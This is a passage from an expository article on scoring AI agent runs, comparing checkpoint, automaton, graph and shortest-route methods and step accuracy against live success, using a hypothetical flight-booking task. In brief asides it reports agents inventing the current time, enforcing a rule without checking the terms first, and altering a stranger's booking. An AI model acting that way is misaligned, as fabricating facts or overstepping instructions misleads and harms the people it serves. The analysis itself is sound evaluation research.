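Pass/fail scoring also gives every failed run a zero. Anthropic recommends partial credit, because a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but can't process the refund is better than one that fails immediately. A tester could award one point for each of the four facts in the booking table. The agent that skipped the undo would score 3, and the one in Run C would score 0. An agent that did nothing would score 1 for leaving ZX7 alone, and so would an agent that found the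 right booking and flight but never made the change, because lookups don't alter the final state.

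## The case for checkpoints and several acceptable paths

To give an agent credit for useful lookups, a tester has to check the steps it takes along the way. The tester can do this without relying on a single recorded run, either by listing a few things that every acceptable run should do or by mapping many acceptable runs. On this view, the problem with a reference trajectory is that it shows only one acceptable run.

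### Checkpoints in a partial order

Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, test agents that use functions such as messages, contacts and reminders. For each task they write a set of checkpoints, which they call milestones, and specify which ones must come before others. In one task, the user asks the agent to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. It has four checkpoints:

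1. The settings database shows that cellular service is on.
2. The agent searches the contacts with the right arguments.
3. The agent calls the message function with the right arguments, after 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains a message to the right number with roughly the right text, after 3.

The first two can happen in either order, so this is a partial order, which fixes the order of only some pairs. The agent may also try to send the message first, get an error, turn the service on and try again, because extra calls don't lower its score.

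Each checkpoint has a similarity function, sim, which compares it with every turn of the run and returns a number from 0 to 1. If a checkpoint covers several fields, the function takes their geometric mean. A message to the right number whose text scores 0.6 therefore gets √(1 × 0.6), or 0.77, while a perfect text to the wrong number gets 0. The software then looks for the best way to assign turns to the checkpoints c₁ to cₘ without breaking the required order:

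score = max over f of (1/m) · Σ sim(cᵢ, f(cᵢ))

Here f(cᵢ) is the turn assigned to checkpoint cᵢ.

Lu and colleagues also define forbidden events, or minefields. If any part of a run resembles one, the whole run scores zero. They use minefields mainly for tasks that the agent can't complete. In one task, the agent needs the current time but has no function that provides it. Calling the function for time differences is a minefield there, because the agent would have to make up the current time, as GPT-4 did.

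An agent can avoid forbidden events by being incapable. A small Mistral model scored 76.8 on the impossible tasks but 29.8 overall, while GPT-4o scored 42.0 on the impossible tasks and 73.0 overall. The Mistral model often wrote code when it should have called a function, and Lu and colleagues treat its high score as a side effect of this.

### Checkpoints for the booking task

A tester could write five checkpoints for the flight change:

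1. The agent opens the record for ZX1.
2. The agent gets a list of Friday flights on the route.
3. ZX1 is on the Friday flight, after 1 and 2.
4. The agent charges the fee for ZX1, after 3.
5. The agent sends the confirmation for ZX1, after 4.

The tester also needs a rule that no other booking may change. The rule can compare the other bookings at the start and end of the run, using something like Lu and colleagues' function for detecting whether a database changed between two checkpoints. A stricter rule treats any change to another booking during the run as a forbidden event. In the table, a run that breaks the rule scores zero.

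| Run | Checkpoints reached | Score if other bookings must be unchanged at the end | Score if they must never change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 5 of 5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 of 5 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 5 of 5 | 1 | 0 |
| D without the undo | 5 of 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds the booking and flight, then stops | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Does nothing | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 |

The first version of the rule matches the customer's judgment on all four original runs, and the agent that stopped halfway now gets a different score from the one that did nothing. The second version makes sense if a temporary change could do harm, for instance if another passenger might take ZX7's old seat before the agent undoes the change.

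The wording of each checkpoint matters too. If checkpoint 5 required only that the outbox contain a confirmation for ZX1, an agent that sent the email first would pass, because the email would still be there after the change and the fee. The tester has to define the checkpoint as the moment the email is sent. An agent that changed ZX1, undid the change, charged the fee and sent the confirmation would also reach all five checkpoints, since ZX1 was on the Friday flight for a while. To catch this, the tester needs a further check at the end. The checkpoints would also miss a fee charged twice. Lu and colleagues report the number of turns separately, but that number doesn't distinguish a second charge from a second lookup.

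### The progress rate

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, use checkpoints mainly to give partial credit. They divide a goal into K subgoals, g₁ to g_K, and define an agent's progress at step t as

rₜ = max over i ≤ t of (1/K) · Σ f(sᵢ, gₖ)

where f is 1 if the state sᵢ shows that subgoal gₖ is complete, and 0 otherwise. The goal "put a clean egg in microwave" has four subgoals: open the fridge, take the egg, clean it and put it in the microwave. Opening the fridge therefore raises progress from 0 to 0.25. Because the formula takes the maximum so far, an agent keeps its credit even if it later undoes its work.

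Partial credit is useful when most agents fail. Llama2-13b and Mistral-7b completed only 2.1% and 3.9% of tasks, but their average progress was 18.9% and 24.6%. The two measures can also rank models differently. CodeLlama-34b made more progress than CodeLlama-13b (30.0% against 25.8%) but completed fewer tasks (7.6% against 10.0%), partly because it often failed to declare that it had finished. A developer looking for a model to improve might therefore prefer CodeLlama-34b, even though a customer would prefer CodeLlama-13b.

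To validate the measure, four of the paper's authors rated the progress of 60 runs on each of eight tasks without seeing the automatic scores. Their average rating had a correlation above 0.95 with the automatic scores on every task. This is good evidence that the software counts subgoals correctly, but weaker evidence that users would judge progress the same way, because the raters had helped design the test and probably had the same subgoals in mind.

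Ma and colleagues also edited about 5% of the problems so that each goal had only one sequence of subgoals. For some science tasks, they added instructions about which tools to use and which rooms to explore. Agents could still take detours between subgoals, but the edits removed some of the alternatives that make scoring hard.

Writing code to detect each subgoal takes time. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) replaces the code with a short grading note for each subgoal and has a language model judge whether the agent achieved it. This is easier to set up for a new task, but the model's mistakes affect the score.

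### A task as a finite automaton

Checkpoints say little about what happens between them. Michelakis, Hadjiyiannis and Stamoulis (2025), in *CORE*, instead describe the whole task as a deterministic finite automaton, which is a set of states with rules for which action leads from one state to another. An action can do one of three things:

- It can move the automaton to a new state, which counts as progress.
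- It can leave the state as it was, as a harmless lookup does.
- It can have no rule in the current state, in which case it counts as harmful.

Before comparing a run with the map, the software removes the harmless actions that changed nothing. It then finds the closest of the "golden" paths, which contain only progress. If d is the edit distance between the two, and a and b are their lengths, then

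path correctness = 1 − 2d / (a + b + d)

A second score averages this with a measure of how many pairs of matching actions are in the right order. The third is the share of harmful calls among the remaining actions, and the fourth gives more weight to harmful calls that come early. Suppose an agent sends the same urgent message three times, so that the second and third calls are harmful. If each step has half the weight of the one before, the weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, so the agent loses 3/7 for the two harmful calls and scores 0.57. The last score, efficiency, is the length of the longest golden path that is no longer than the full run, divided by the number of calls in the run.

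Suppose the map for the booking task requires the three lookups in any order, then the change, the fee and the confirmation. It also allows the agent to read the policy or look up other bookings at any time.

| Run | Path correctness | Harmful calls | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0 of 6 | 0.86 |
| B | 1.00 | 0 of 6 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.47 | 3 of 5 | 1.00 |
| D | 0.75 | 2 of 8 | 0.67 |
| D without the undo | 0.86 | 1 of 7 | 0.75 |

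Runs A and B get full marks for correctness, as they should. Run C fails but still gets a perfect efficiency score because it makes as many calls as the reference, so that score is useful only for runs that succeed. The undo is again a problem because the map has no rule for it. It counts as a second harmful call, and the agent would score better on all three measures by leaving ZX7 on the wrong flight.

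Adding the undo to the map isn't simple. A harmful call leaves the automaton in its old state even though the real database has changed, so it has no state in which ZX7 is on the wrong flight and the undo is the right action. The tester could add such a state, but then the mistaken change would have a rule and would no longer count as harmful. Michelakis and colleagues want to penalize an action and its reversal because a network failure between the two could leave the mistake in place. That risk is a good reason to penalize the wrong change, but not the undo.

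One study tested eight language models in simulated settings such as a farm, a bank and a smart home, and compared scores for the agents' paths with a check of the final state. In legal compliance tasks, every final state was correct, but average path correctness was only 0.41. In one example, the user asked the agent to check whether a rule was in the terms of service and, if so, to enforce it, but the agent enforced the rule without checking.

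These results don't show how often the map is right, because the comparison was with another automatic check, not with human verdicts. Some of the low scores could come from acceptable routes that the maps leave out. In a variant of the test, the software also used repaired copies of the agent's own run as references. This raised average path correctness from 0.57 to 0.81 on desktop tasks, so scores depend heavily on the choice of references.

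### Maps made from several demonstrations

For 119 of its tasks, *ElderBench* merges several human demonstrations into one graph. Software compares the text, components and other features of each screen to identify equivalent screens, which become one node. The recorded actions become the links between nodes. An agent succeeds if its actions lead to the final node and it declares the task finished.

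Merging demonstrations into a graph produces routes that nobody demonstrated. If two people reach the same screen in different ways and then continue in different ways, the graph contains four routes. This saves work but relies on the two screens being equivalent. If one person had already added an item to a shopping basket and the screen didn't show it, a route that began with the other person's steps and finished with this person's could end with an empty basket.

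The best score on *ElderBench*'s graph tasks was 31%, compared with 76% on its live tasks. The paper suggests that the graphs may partly explain the gap, since every action has to match a recorded link, but the two sets also contain different tasks and apps. Its AI judge for live runs agreed with people on 93% of one agent's runs, but that check did not cover the graphs.

*ColorBench* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lets agents move around a merged graph as if it were a phone. The graph covers 175 tasks in 21 apps, with at least two correct routes and several common wrong turns for each task. An agent that takes a recorded wrong turn can go back and continue. The test can therefore measure some kinds of recovery without risking a real payment, but it can't cover mistakes that nobody recorded.

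Im and colleagues avoid merging. They list the valid actions at each step of a single default trajectory. Two language models suggest candidates, human annotators add and remove actions, and three annotators vote on the final list. An agent gets credit for a valid alternative, but the test is still teacher-forced, so it continues from the default action. For 105 tasks, annotators had to go through 991 screens, compared with an estimated 6,533 for recording every valid route.

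The table shows the same agent's success rate on these tasks under four scoring methods. Human judges read the agent's live runs.

| Method | All tasks | Tasks with complex screens |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges, live runs | 32.3% | 17.4% |
| State checks, live runs | 30.6% | 14.6% |
| One valid action per step | 16.2% | 29.2% |
| Several valid actions per step | 34.0% | 47.9% |

Accepting alternatives doubled the agent's overall score and brought it close to the score from human evaluators. Im and colleagues describe this as 94.72% agreement with the evaluators, but that percentage compares only the two overall success rates, not the verdicts on individual runs. On tasks with complex screens, the method's success rate was nearly three times the evaluators', and its lower scores on other tasks partly offset this in the overall rate.

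Im and colleagues attribute the overestimate to the default trajectory, which is usually short. In a live run, an agent that chooses a valid but longer route has to finish it, but here the tester puts the agent back on the short one. This fits the table, where even the test with one valid action per step overestimated success on these tasks, though there were only 16 of them.

*OpenCUA* (2025) also lists several valid actions for each step of 100 desktop tasks. Agents with higher step scores also tend to succeed more often in live runs of up to 15 steps. *OpenCUA* describes this link as expected, because the 15-step limit leaves agents little room to recover from mistakes.

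### Learning the essential steps from passing runs

Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026), in *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples*, try to find checkpoints automatically from 2 to 10 runs that are known to be correct. They first turn each run into a prefix tree, with screenshots as nodes and actions as links. To merge the trees, the software compares screenshots using measures of visual similarity, with a language model judging unclear cases. For example, the comparison should ignore a different clock time but not a different error message.

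The next step uses dominance, a concept from compiler theory. One state dominates another if every route from the start to the second state passes through the first. The software keeps only the states that dominate a successful ending and treats them as essential. A loading screen that some runs skip isn't essential. A new run passes if it contains all the essential states in order and ends in the right one, whatever else happens in between.

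In a test with a code editor, Sharma and colleagues built the map from three passing runs and used it to judge 25 others. All 25 verdicts were correct, while the agent's own reports of success or failure were 82.2% accurate. The test was easy in one respect, because most failures came from a machine where the researchers had deliberately left an extension uninstalled. With only 25 runs, the true error rate could be as high as about 11%. The method was worse at explaining failures. It correctly attributed them to the agent in 1 of 3 cases and to the product in 8 of 11.

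A few passing runs can easily share a step that isn't necessary. Suppose 90% of acceptable runs look up the customer first. The chance that three randomly chosen runs all do so is 0.9³, or 73%, and with ten runs it is still 35%. When that happens, the map would reject the other 10% of acceptable runs.

Passing runs also can't show what an agent must not do, so someone still has to write the rule about other bookings. The variant of Run D without the undo contains every essential step in the right order and ends with the same confirmation, so it would pass unless the final-state check included ZX7.

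### Counting the actions still needed

The methods so far compare a run with routes that someone chose or recorded. *DetourBench* (2026) instead calculates the shortest route from wherever the agent ended up. In its 25 main tasks, the agent reads records and then makes a decision, in areas such as banking and freight. A task's state consists of the records the agent has opened, the credentials it has obtained and whether it has made a right or wrong final decision.

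A breadth-first search examines every state that is one action from the start, then every state that is two actions away, and so on. The first success it finds must therefore be on a shortest route, whose length is L. The same search from the agent's last state gives R, the fewest actions still needed. If the agent has taken C actions, then

progress = 1 − R/L

detour = (C + R − L) / L

A wrong final decision can't be reversed, so R has no value and the paper reports such runs separately.

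In one freight task, L is 20 and agents may take up to 30 actions. Six runs by three models failed. Two agents gave up after 25 and 26 actions, one action short of finishing, so their progress was 0.95. Three used all 30 actions and ended one to three short. The sixth chose the wrong plan. An agent that never found the important records would have progress near zero.

The method also solves the undo problem. The tasks in *DetourBench* have no undo function, but the same calculation works for the booking example if all six reference steps are necessary. In that case, the number of wasted actions is C + R − 6.

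| Run | Actions taken | Fewest still needed | Wasted actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C, if it stops after step 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| C, complete | 6 | No route left | No value |
| D | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| D without the undo | 8 | 1 | 3 |

In Run D, opening ZX7 wastes one action. Changing it wastes two, because the agent must take another action to reverse the change. The undo wastes nothing, since it is the next step on the shortest route to success. Skipping the undo no longer improves the score, and it leaves the run unfinished. Run C becomes irreversible when the agent emails the wrong confirmation. Counting wasted actions applies the same idea as the dynamic oracle in parsing, which counts lost links.

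In the paper's results, models that succeeded equally often still differed in efficiency. Five models made 375 runs, and every model solved eight of the tasks every time. On one of these tasks, where the shortest route had 15 actions, Claude Opus 5 took 17.0 actions on average and GLM-5.2 took 21.7. Neither model repeated an action or made an invalid call. GLM-5.2 took more actions because it opened more records that it didn't need.

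A long detour can reflect bad luck or reasonable caution as well as poor judgement. The search that finds the shortest route has access to the contents of every record, while an agent may have to open several similar records to find the right one. *DetourBench* partly allows for this by requiring even the shortest route to include the evidence, but the search still always picks the right candidate first.

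The limit on actions matters too. Of the 99 failed runs, 95 ended because the agent reached it, and 47 of those were at most two actions from success. A slightly higher limit could have changed many verdicts, but the researchers didn't test other limits.

### Who draws the map

All these methods move work from recording a run to describing a task. Two experts created Lu and colleagues' 1,032 test scenarios. One expert wrote each scenario and the other tried to complete it, and they then ran several agents on it at least four times to find faulty checkpoints. They built harder scenarios from simple ones so they could reuse many checkpoints. Lu and colleagues still say the work requires detailed knowledge of the functions and many revisions, which makes the test hard to expand. State checks on live phones also take a lot of code, about 150 lines per task in AndroidWorld by Im and colleagues'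 count.

No author thinks of everything, and the methods treat omissions differently.

| Method | Source of the map | If an acceptable route is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Two experts | The agent loses credit for any checkpoint it skips |
| Michelakis and colleagues | Automata checked by hand | Its unlisted actions count as harmful |
| *ElderBench* | Several human demonstrations | Its actions match no link in the graph |
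| Im and colleagues | One recording plus annotators | One unlisted action fails the task |
| Sharma and colleagues | 2–10 passing runs | The run fails if it skips a state they all share |
| *DetourBench* | Search through a built environment | The environment doesn't allow it |

Treating unknown actions as harmful is reasonable for a robot arm or a bank transfer, where a wrong action could be dangerous. For a web search, it would mostly penalize agents for taking initiative. Checkpoints are more lenient because only the listed items affect the score, so harmful actions that nobody thought to forbid also go unpenalized.

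Exact search avoids omissions only by restricting what an agent can do. The task writers still decide which records are necessary and which decision is correct. They tested only four of the 25 tasks to see whether changing the evidence would change the right decision. They also chose most of the tasks partly because those tasks showed differences between models, so the results don't indicate how common such differences are in ordinary work.

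The search quickly becomes impossible in larger environments. If an agent could move any of the 2,000 reservations in τ-bench's airline to any of its 300 flights, it would have 600,000 possible changes at each step and about 2 × 10¹⁷ sequences of three changes. An expert can often work out the remaining steps by hand, as in the booking table, but this doesn't prove that no shorter route exists.

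## Does agreement with the reference predict task success?

Mapping the acceptable paths through a task takes expert work, so many developers still report teacher-forced step accuracy. This measure is useful only if agents with high step accuracy also tend to complete tasks in live runs. They mostly do when the agents being compared differ widely in ability, but step accuracy is a much weaker guide among agents of similar ability. Researchers have tested the proposed improvements on only a few models.

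### A lower bound on live success

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, prove a lower bound on an agent's chance of success in a live run:

success ≥ 1 − H · C · (1 − M − v)

Here H is the number of steps, M is the agent's step accuracy, and v is the average probability that the agent, in a recorded state, picks a valid action other than the recorded one. C measures how much the agent's states differ from the recorded ones. It is the largest ratio, across all states and steps, of the agent's chance of being in a state to that state's share of the recordings. The lowest and best possible value of C is 1.

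The proof has four steps:

1. A failed run contains at least one invalid action. The chance of failure is therefore at most the sum of the chances of an invalid action at each step.
2. In the recorded states, the agent picks the recorded action with probability M and another valid action with probability v. The rest, 1 − M − v, is its chance of an invalid action.
3. In a live run, the agent may spend more time in the states where it does badly, but at most C times as much. Its chance of an invalid action at any step is therefore at most C · (1 − M − v).
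4. Adding this up over H steps limits the chance of failure, and subtracting the total from 1 gives the bound.

The table applies the bound to two invented agents on a ten-step task, with C = 1.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Step accuracy (M) | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Valid actions not in the recording (v) | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Invalid actions | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Guaranteed chance of success | 0.80 | 0.90 |

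Agent 2 has the lower step accuracy but the higher guarantee, because it makes half as many errors. An ordinary recorded test doesn't measure v, so a tester who knows only M must assume v is zero. The guarantee then falls to 0 for Agent 1 and becomes negative, and therefore uninformative, for Agent 2. A tester could estimate M + v by listing every valid action at each step, as Im and colleagues did for phone tasks.

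Yang and colleagues give an example with a single decision between the recorded action, another valid action and an invalid one. One agent picks them with probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and another with probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The second agent's step accuracy is twice as high, but it succeeds 50% of the time, compared with 90% for the first. Training that rewards only the recorded action can shift an agent's probabilities in this way, because a valid alternative earns no more reward than an error.

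### Where the assumptions fail

The first assumption is that every failed run contains an invalid action. This is mostly reasonable, although an agent could fail by taking a valid but slow route until it reaches the step limit. The second assumption is that the recorded action is always valid. Yang and colleagues found errors in the action type or coordinates of about 20% of steps in AndroidControl, a dataset of phone tasks, so they used a cleaned subset in their tests.

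The third assumption, that the agent never reaches a state absent from the recordings, is the hardest to satisfy. If the agent does reach one, C has no finite value, because calculating it means dividing by that state's share of the recordings, which is zero. The agents in Runs C and D of the booking example could have the same M and v, because those are averages over recorded states only. The bound therefore can't be used to predict which agent will recover.

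This assumption also conflicts with the bound's credit for valid alternatives. In the proof, the state includes the agent's history, so if each task has only one recording, even a valid alternative creates a history that isn't in the recordings. The agent in Run A leaves the recorded states as soon as it reads the policy. Counting its choice in v is justified only if another recording continues from there or the history makes no difference.

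A weaker guarantee holds without this assumption. In a deterministic environment, an agent that matches a correct recording at every step must succeed. If all tasks have H steps, an agent with step accuracy M therefore has a chance of success of at least 1 − H · (1 − M). With ten steps, an agent needs a step accuracy of 98% to guarantee a success rate of at least 80%.

Assuming C = 1 is also unrealistic under the paper's definition, which compares the agent's state at one step with the recorded states from all steps together. In a ten-step recording, each state makes up a tenth of the recorded states, but an agent that follows the recording exactly is certain to be in the third state at step 3, so C is 10. The guarantee for Agent 1 would then be 1 − 10 · 10 · 0.02, or −1. Comparing each step only with the same step in the recordings would fix this. As it stands, the bound is more useful for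 explaining why step accuracy can mislead than for predicting an agent's success rate.

### Tests on models in training

Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on recorded steps to train phone agents with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and saved versions during training. Across these versions, step accuracy on AndroidControl had a correlation of 0.76 with live success on AndroidWorld, where checks of the phone's state determine success.

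The correlation was stronger for models trained with KL regularization, a penalty for moving away from the model's starting behaviour, than for models trained without it (0.89 versus 0.63). This fits the theory, since a model that changes less is less likely to visit new states or switch to valid actions that don't match the recordings. But the reported p-values imply only about 14 versions in each group, so the difference could plausibly be chance. Versions from the same training run also aren't independent evidence.

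The theory also implies that the problem should mostly disappear when a task has one step and one right answer. Yang and colleagues trained models to click a named item on a screen, and the models' scores on two tests of this skill had a correlation of about 0.98 without the penalty. Because both tests used fixed screenshots, this shows that the skill carries over to new screens but doesn't show whether it leads to success in live tasks.

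Changes to the training method can affect the two scores very differently. The table shows four versions of the same 3-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Step accuracy (AndroidControl) | Live success (AndroidWorld) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on recordings | 45.7% | 5.2% |
| Fine-tuning with extra weight on actions | 44.5% | 13.0% |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning | 55.8% | 25.2% |
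| The same, plus reinforcement learning, with no written reasoning | 48.7% | 12.2% |

The first two versions have nearly the same step accuracy, but the first completed 6 of 115 live tasks and the second completed 15. Removing the reasoning that the model writes before acting lowered step accuracy by 7 points and live success by more than half. But on recorded web tasks, the version without reasoning scored slightly higher, 43.4% compared with 42.7%. A developer who looked only at that test might have removed the reasoning to save time.

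### The same agents scored both ways

In an earlier study, *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) tested web agents, including their own SeeAct, on both recorded tasks and live websites. The agents' success rates on live websites were higher than their teacher-forced task scores, and two models swapped places in the ranking. *UItron* (2025) also reported higher scores in live runs. Live scores should be higher if many mismatches are harmless or if live agents correct many of their mistakes.

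Low scores aren't a serious problem if they still rank agents correctly. Yang and colleagues report step accuracy on AndroidControl and live success on AndroidWorld for 13 single-model phone agents. The correlation between the two scores is 0.87, or 0.81 without the weakest agent, which is strong for two tests with different tasks and apps.

A developer usually wants to know which of two agents is better. The 13 agents form 78 pairs, and the table shows how often the agent with higher step accuracy also had higher live success.

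| Difference in step accuracy | Pairs | Higher live success | Lower live success | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5 points | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| More than 5 points | 56 | 51 | 4 | 1 |

Step accuracy therefore distinguishes weak agents from strong ones well, but it is not much better than chance at ranking close pairs. Noise partly explains the poor result on close pairs, since the recorded test has only 398 steps, which gives each score a margin of error of about five points, and the live test has only 115 tasks.

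Training on recordings may also inflate step accuracy. Seven of the 11 wrong predictions involve the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter GUI-Libra models, whose training data included AndroidControl demonstrations. In all seven, a general-purpose model had lower step accuracy but higher live success. For example, GUI-Libra-3B scored 57.3% on recorded steps and 25.2% live, while the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 56.5% and 32.2%. The smaller model may have learned which of several valid actions the annotators tended to choose, which would help it match recordings but not finish tasks.

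The relationship is weaker on the web. For the 13 agents that Yang and colleagues tested on both recorded and live websites, scores on the two have a correlation of 0.73, which falls to 0.43 without the weakest agent. GPT-4.1, paired with a second model that locates items on the screen, had a lower step accuracy than Qwen2.5-VL-32B (40.1% compared with 44.9%) but succeeded on more of the live tasks (29.7% compared with 13.5%). AI judges decided whether the live runs succeeded, so their mistakes could explain some of the disagreement.

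### Stopping at the first mismatch

One possible fix is to let the agent build its own history of actions and reasoning, but end the test of a task at the first action that doesn't match the recording. *UI-S1* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does this with the AndroidControl recordings. The agent sees the first recorded screen and chooses an action. If the action matches, the agent sees the next recorded screen.

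This avoids two of the problems with positional matching. The tester never compares actions after the agent has left the recorded states, and one mistake can't count several times. Progress on each task is the number of matching steps divided by the length of the recording. The overall score is the average of mean progress and the share of tasks with every step matched.

Lu and colleagues compared several scores with live success on AndroidWorld using R², the share of the variation in live success that a straight-line fit to the score accounts for. R² was 0.934 for the new score, 0.470 for ordinary step accuracy on AndroidControl, and 0.398 for step accuracy on GUI Odyssey, another set of phone recordings.

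AgentCPM-GUI-8B and UI-S1-7B had almost the same step accuracy, at 69.2% and 68.2%, but completed 16.4% and 34.0% of live tasks. The new score, which requires agents to work from their own histories, showed a gap between them, with AgentCPM-GUI-8B at 13.9 and UI-S1-7B at 24.4.

The new score missed other differences. Qwen2.5VL-32B scored 14.0, about the same as AgentCPM-GUI-8B, but completed 31.5% of live tasks, nearly twice as many. This may be because it often takes valid routes that aren't in the recordings or recovers well from errors, and the score gives no credit for either.

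The R² of 0.934 is also hard to reconcile with the paper's published results. Lu and colleagues don't state how many models they used for the fit. Their main results include both scores for seven models, which give an R² of about 0.59. Six models also have a published step accuracy on AndroidControl. For these six, R² is about 0.7 for the new score and 0.5 for step accuracy, so the new score still does better, but by much less than in the headline figures.

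Stopping at the first mismatch may account for some of the improvement, along with keeping the agent's own history. Suppose two agents match the recording on 70% and 80% of steps. If steps were independent, they would match every step of a five-step task 17% and 33% of the time. Stopping at the first mismatch therefore magnifies small differences in step accuracy, much as live runs do, and this could improve the fit even without the agent's own history. A whole-task score for the teacher-forced tests would help separate the two effects, but Lu and colleagues report only step-level scores for them.

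Their training experiments provide some evidence that the history matters. The table compares versions of Qwen2.5VL-7B. "Own-history score" is the new score, and the last column shows live success on AndroidWorld.

| Training | Step accuracy | Own-history score | Live success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 13.0 | 14.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with the recorded history | 59.0% | 14.4 | 15.7% |
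| Fine-tuning on recordings | 56.1% | 13.2 | 21.7% |
| Reinforcement learning with the model's own history | 66.8% | 23.3 | 30.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with the model's own history | 68.2% | 24.4 | 34.0% |

Reinforcement learning with the recorded history raised step accuracy by 6.3 points but live success by only 0.8, or about one task. The own-history score barely moved, so it matched the live result better. However, it also barely moved when fine-tuning raised live success by 6.8 points. Training for the last two versions closely resembled the own-history test and used recordings from the same dataset, which partly explains their high scores on it.

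### Returning to the recorded history after a mismatch

Stopping at the first mismatch discards the rest of the recording. The hybrid that Qu and colleagues propose continues to the end, keeping the agent's own history only where its action matched the reference. An agent that diverges at step 2 of 20 is therefore still tested on the remaining 18 steps. But like teacher forcing, the hybrid hides the consequences of every divergence.

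They compared the hybrid with live success on AndroidWorld for six models. The scores for recorded steps are averages across several datasets.

| Model | Ordinary step accuracy | Hybrid step accuracy | Live success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct | 56.7% | 55.9% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 60.4% | 62.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 54.5% | 57.7% | 52.0% |
| UI-Venus-Navi-72B | 74.1% | 76.2% | 65.9% |
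| GUI-Owl-7B | 65.5% | 67.4% | 66.4% |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 71.0% | 71.7% | 67.0% |

R² was 0.62 for the hybrid and 0.48 for ordinary step accuracy. The correlation between rankings was 0.77 for the hybrid and 0.66 for ordinary step accuracy. A progress score that Qu and colleagues based on the hybrid had an R² of 0.54.

The hybrid's advantage over ordinary step accuracy depends on one model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct. Without it, R² is 0.65 for the hybrid and 0.67 for ordinary step accuracy. The two rankings differ only in the order of Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking. Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking succeeds four times as often in live runs, but ordinary step accuracy ranks it lower. The hybrid corrects this. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and neither score reaches it. Qu and colleagues describe the hybrid as an approximation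 of live tests, not a substitute for them.

A more detailed experiment shows that the history can strongly affect individual decisions. The researchers sampled each model's answer to each of 3,438 recorded steps 512 times, both with the recorded history and with the hybrid. For GUI-Owl-7B, the chance of choosing the recorded action rose by an average of 0.45 on the steps where it rose, and fell by an average of 0.39 on the steps where it fell. Because these changes mostly cancelled out, the model's average step accuracy across the full datasets changed by only about two points.

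The gains were mainly on steps where the model had been inconsistent, such as late steps that depended on details from earlier screens, while the losses were mainly on steps it had usually got right, where the extra history may have distracted it. Qu and colleagues also varied how much of the history came from the model's own successful attempts. GUI-Owl-7B matched the recording more often as that share grew, particularly when its own steps were the most recent.

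### Why a high correlation doesn't validate a single verdict

All these results relate a model's average score on recordings to its average score in live runs. These averages can hide errors on individual runs. Suppose a test rejects every failed run but also half of the successful ones, for every model. Models with true success rates of 20%, 40% and 60% would score 10%, 20% and 30%. The scores would correlate perfectly with the true success rates, and the test would rank the models correctly. But 43% of the best model's runs that the test marked as failures would be successes.

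The booking example shows how this could happen. The table gives the progress each run would make if the test ended at the first mismatch.

| Run | Would the customer accept the result? | Progress before the first mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| B | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C | No | 1 of 6 |
| D | Yes, after an undo | 1 of 6 |

The only failed run ties for the best score. The agents in Runs A and B score zero because they differ harmlessly from the reference at step 1, while the agents in Runs C and D match one step before making a real mistake. Over thousands of tasks, a competent agent would probably still match more steps before diverging than an incompetent one, since both would differ harmlessly at times but the incompetent agent would also make more errors. For a single run, you can't tell from the score whether the agent made an error or just differed harmlessly from the reference.

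The correlation between agreement with the reference and task success may not hold for a new kind of agent. If a test rejects half of one model's good runs but only a quarter of another's, the scores will overstate how well the second model does relative to the first. A model trained on the annotators' demonstrations could gain this advantage over one trained on other data.

Live success also depends on the software around the model, so the rate that a recorded test is meant to predict can vary for the same model. Yang and colleagues measured 30.4% on AndroidWorld for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on its own and 39.1% when it also wrote a summary after each step. Qu and colleagues list 47.6% for the same model. These differences are larger than many of the gaps between models that a recorded test is supposed to predict. A developer who relies on such a test would need to check it against live runs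 with the same software.

To check whether the recorded test judges individual runs correctly, researchers would have to execute each agent's actions, judge the outcome, and compare that judgement with the test's verdict on the same task. A table of matches and mismatches would show how often the test fails good runs and passes bad ones. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Qu and colleagues report such a table.

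## Does a correct result show that the run was acceptable?

Even an accurate check of the result may not show whether a run was acceptable. Run D passes τ-bench's check because both bookings end up correct, although the agent briefly moved a stranger's booking to Friday. Researchers disagree about how much this should matter.

One side holds that a verified result is enough, and that any score for the route reflects someone's idea of how the job should go. Anthropic's advice to grade results rests on this view. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on business workflows, shows that a check on results can be strict. In all 507 cases, its evaluator compares the final database with the required one and rejects duplicate records and changes to unrelated records. The agent may look things up in any order, recover from a failed call or ask extra questions.

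Critics of scoring only the final state argue that it leaves out too much. The agent may have guessed correctly, wasted a lot of computing time, broken a rule or done harm that it later reversed. These critics also object that developers often train new agents on runs that passed, which treats a clumsy run as just as good an example as a careful one.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating "process quality" as one thing. It covers at least three requirements:

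- Efficiency means finishing without unnecessary steps, time or cost.
- Soundness of method means having good evidence for each action, so that success doesn't depend on a guess.
- Compliance means following the rules of the job, whatever the result.

A run can meet one of these and fail another. All the runs in the table end with the correct bookings.

| Run | Efficiency | Soundness | Compliance |
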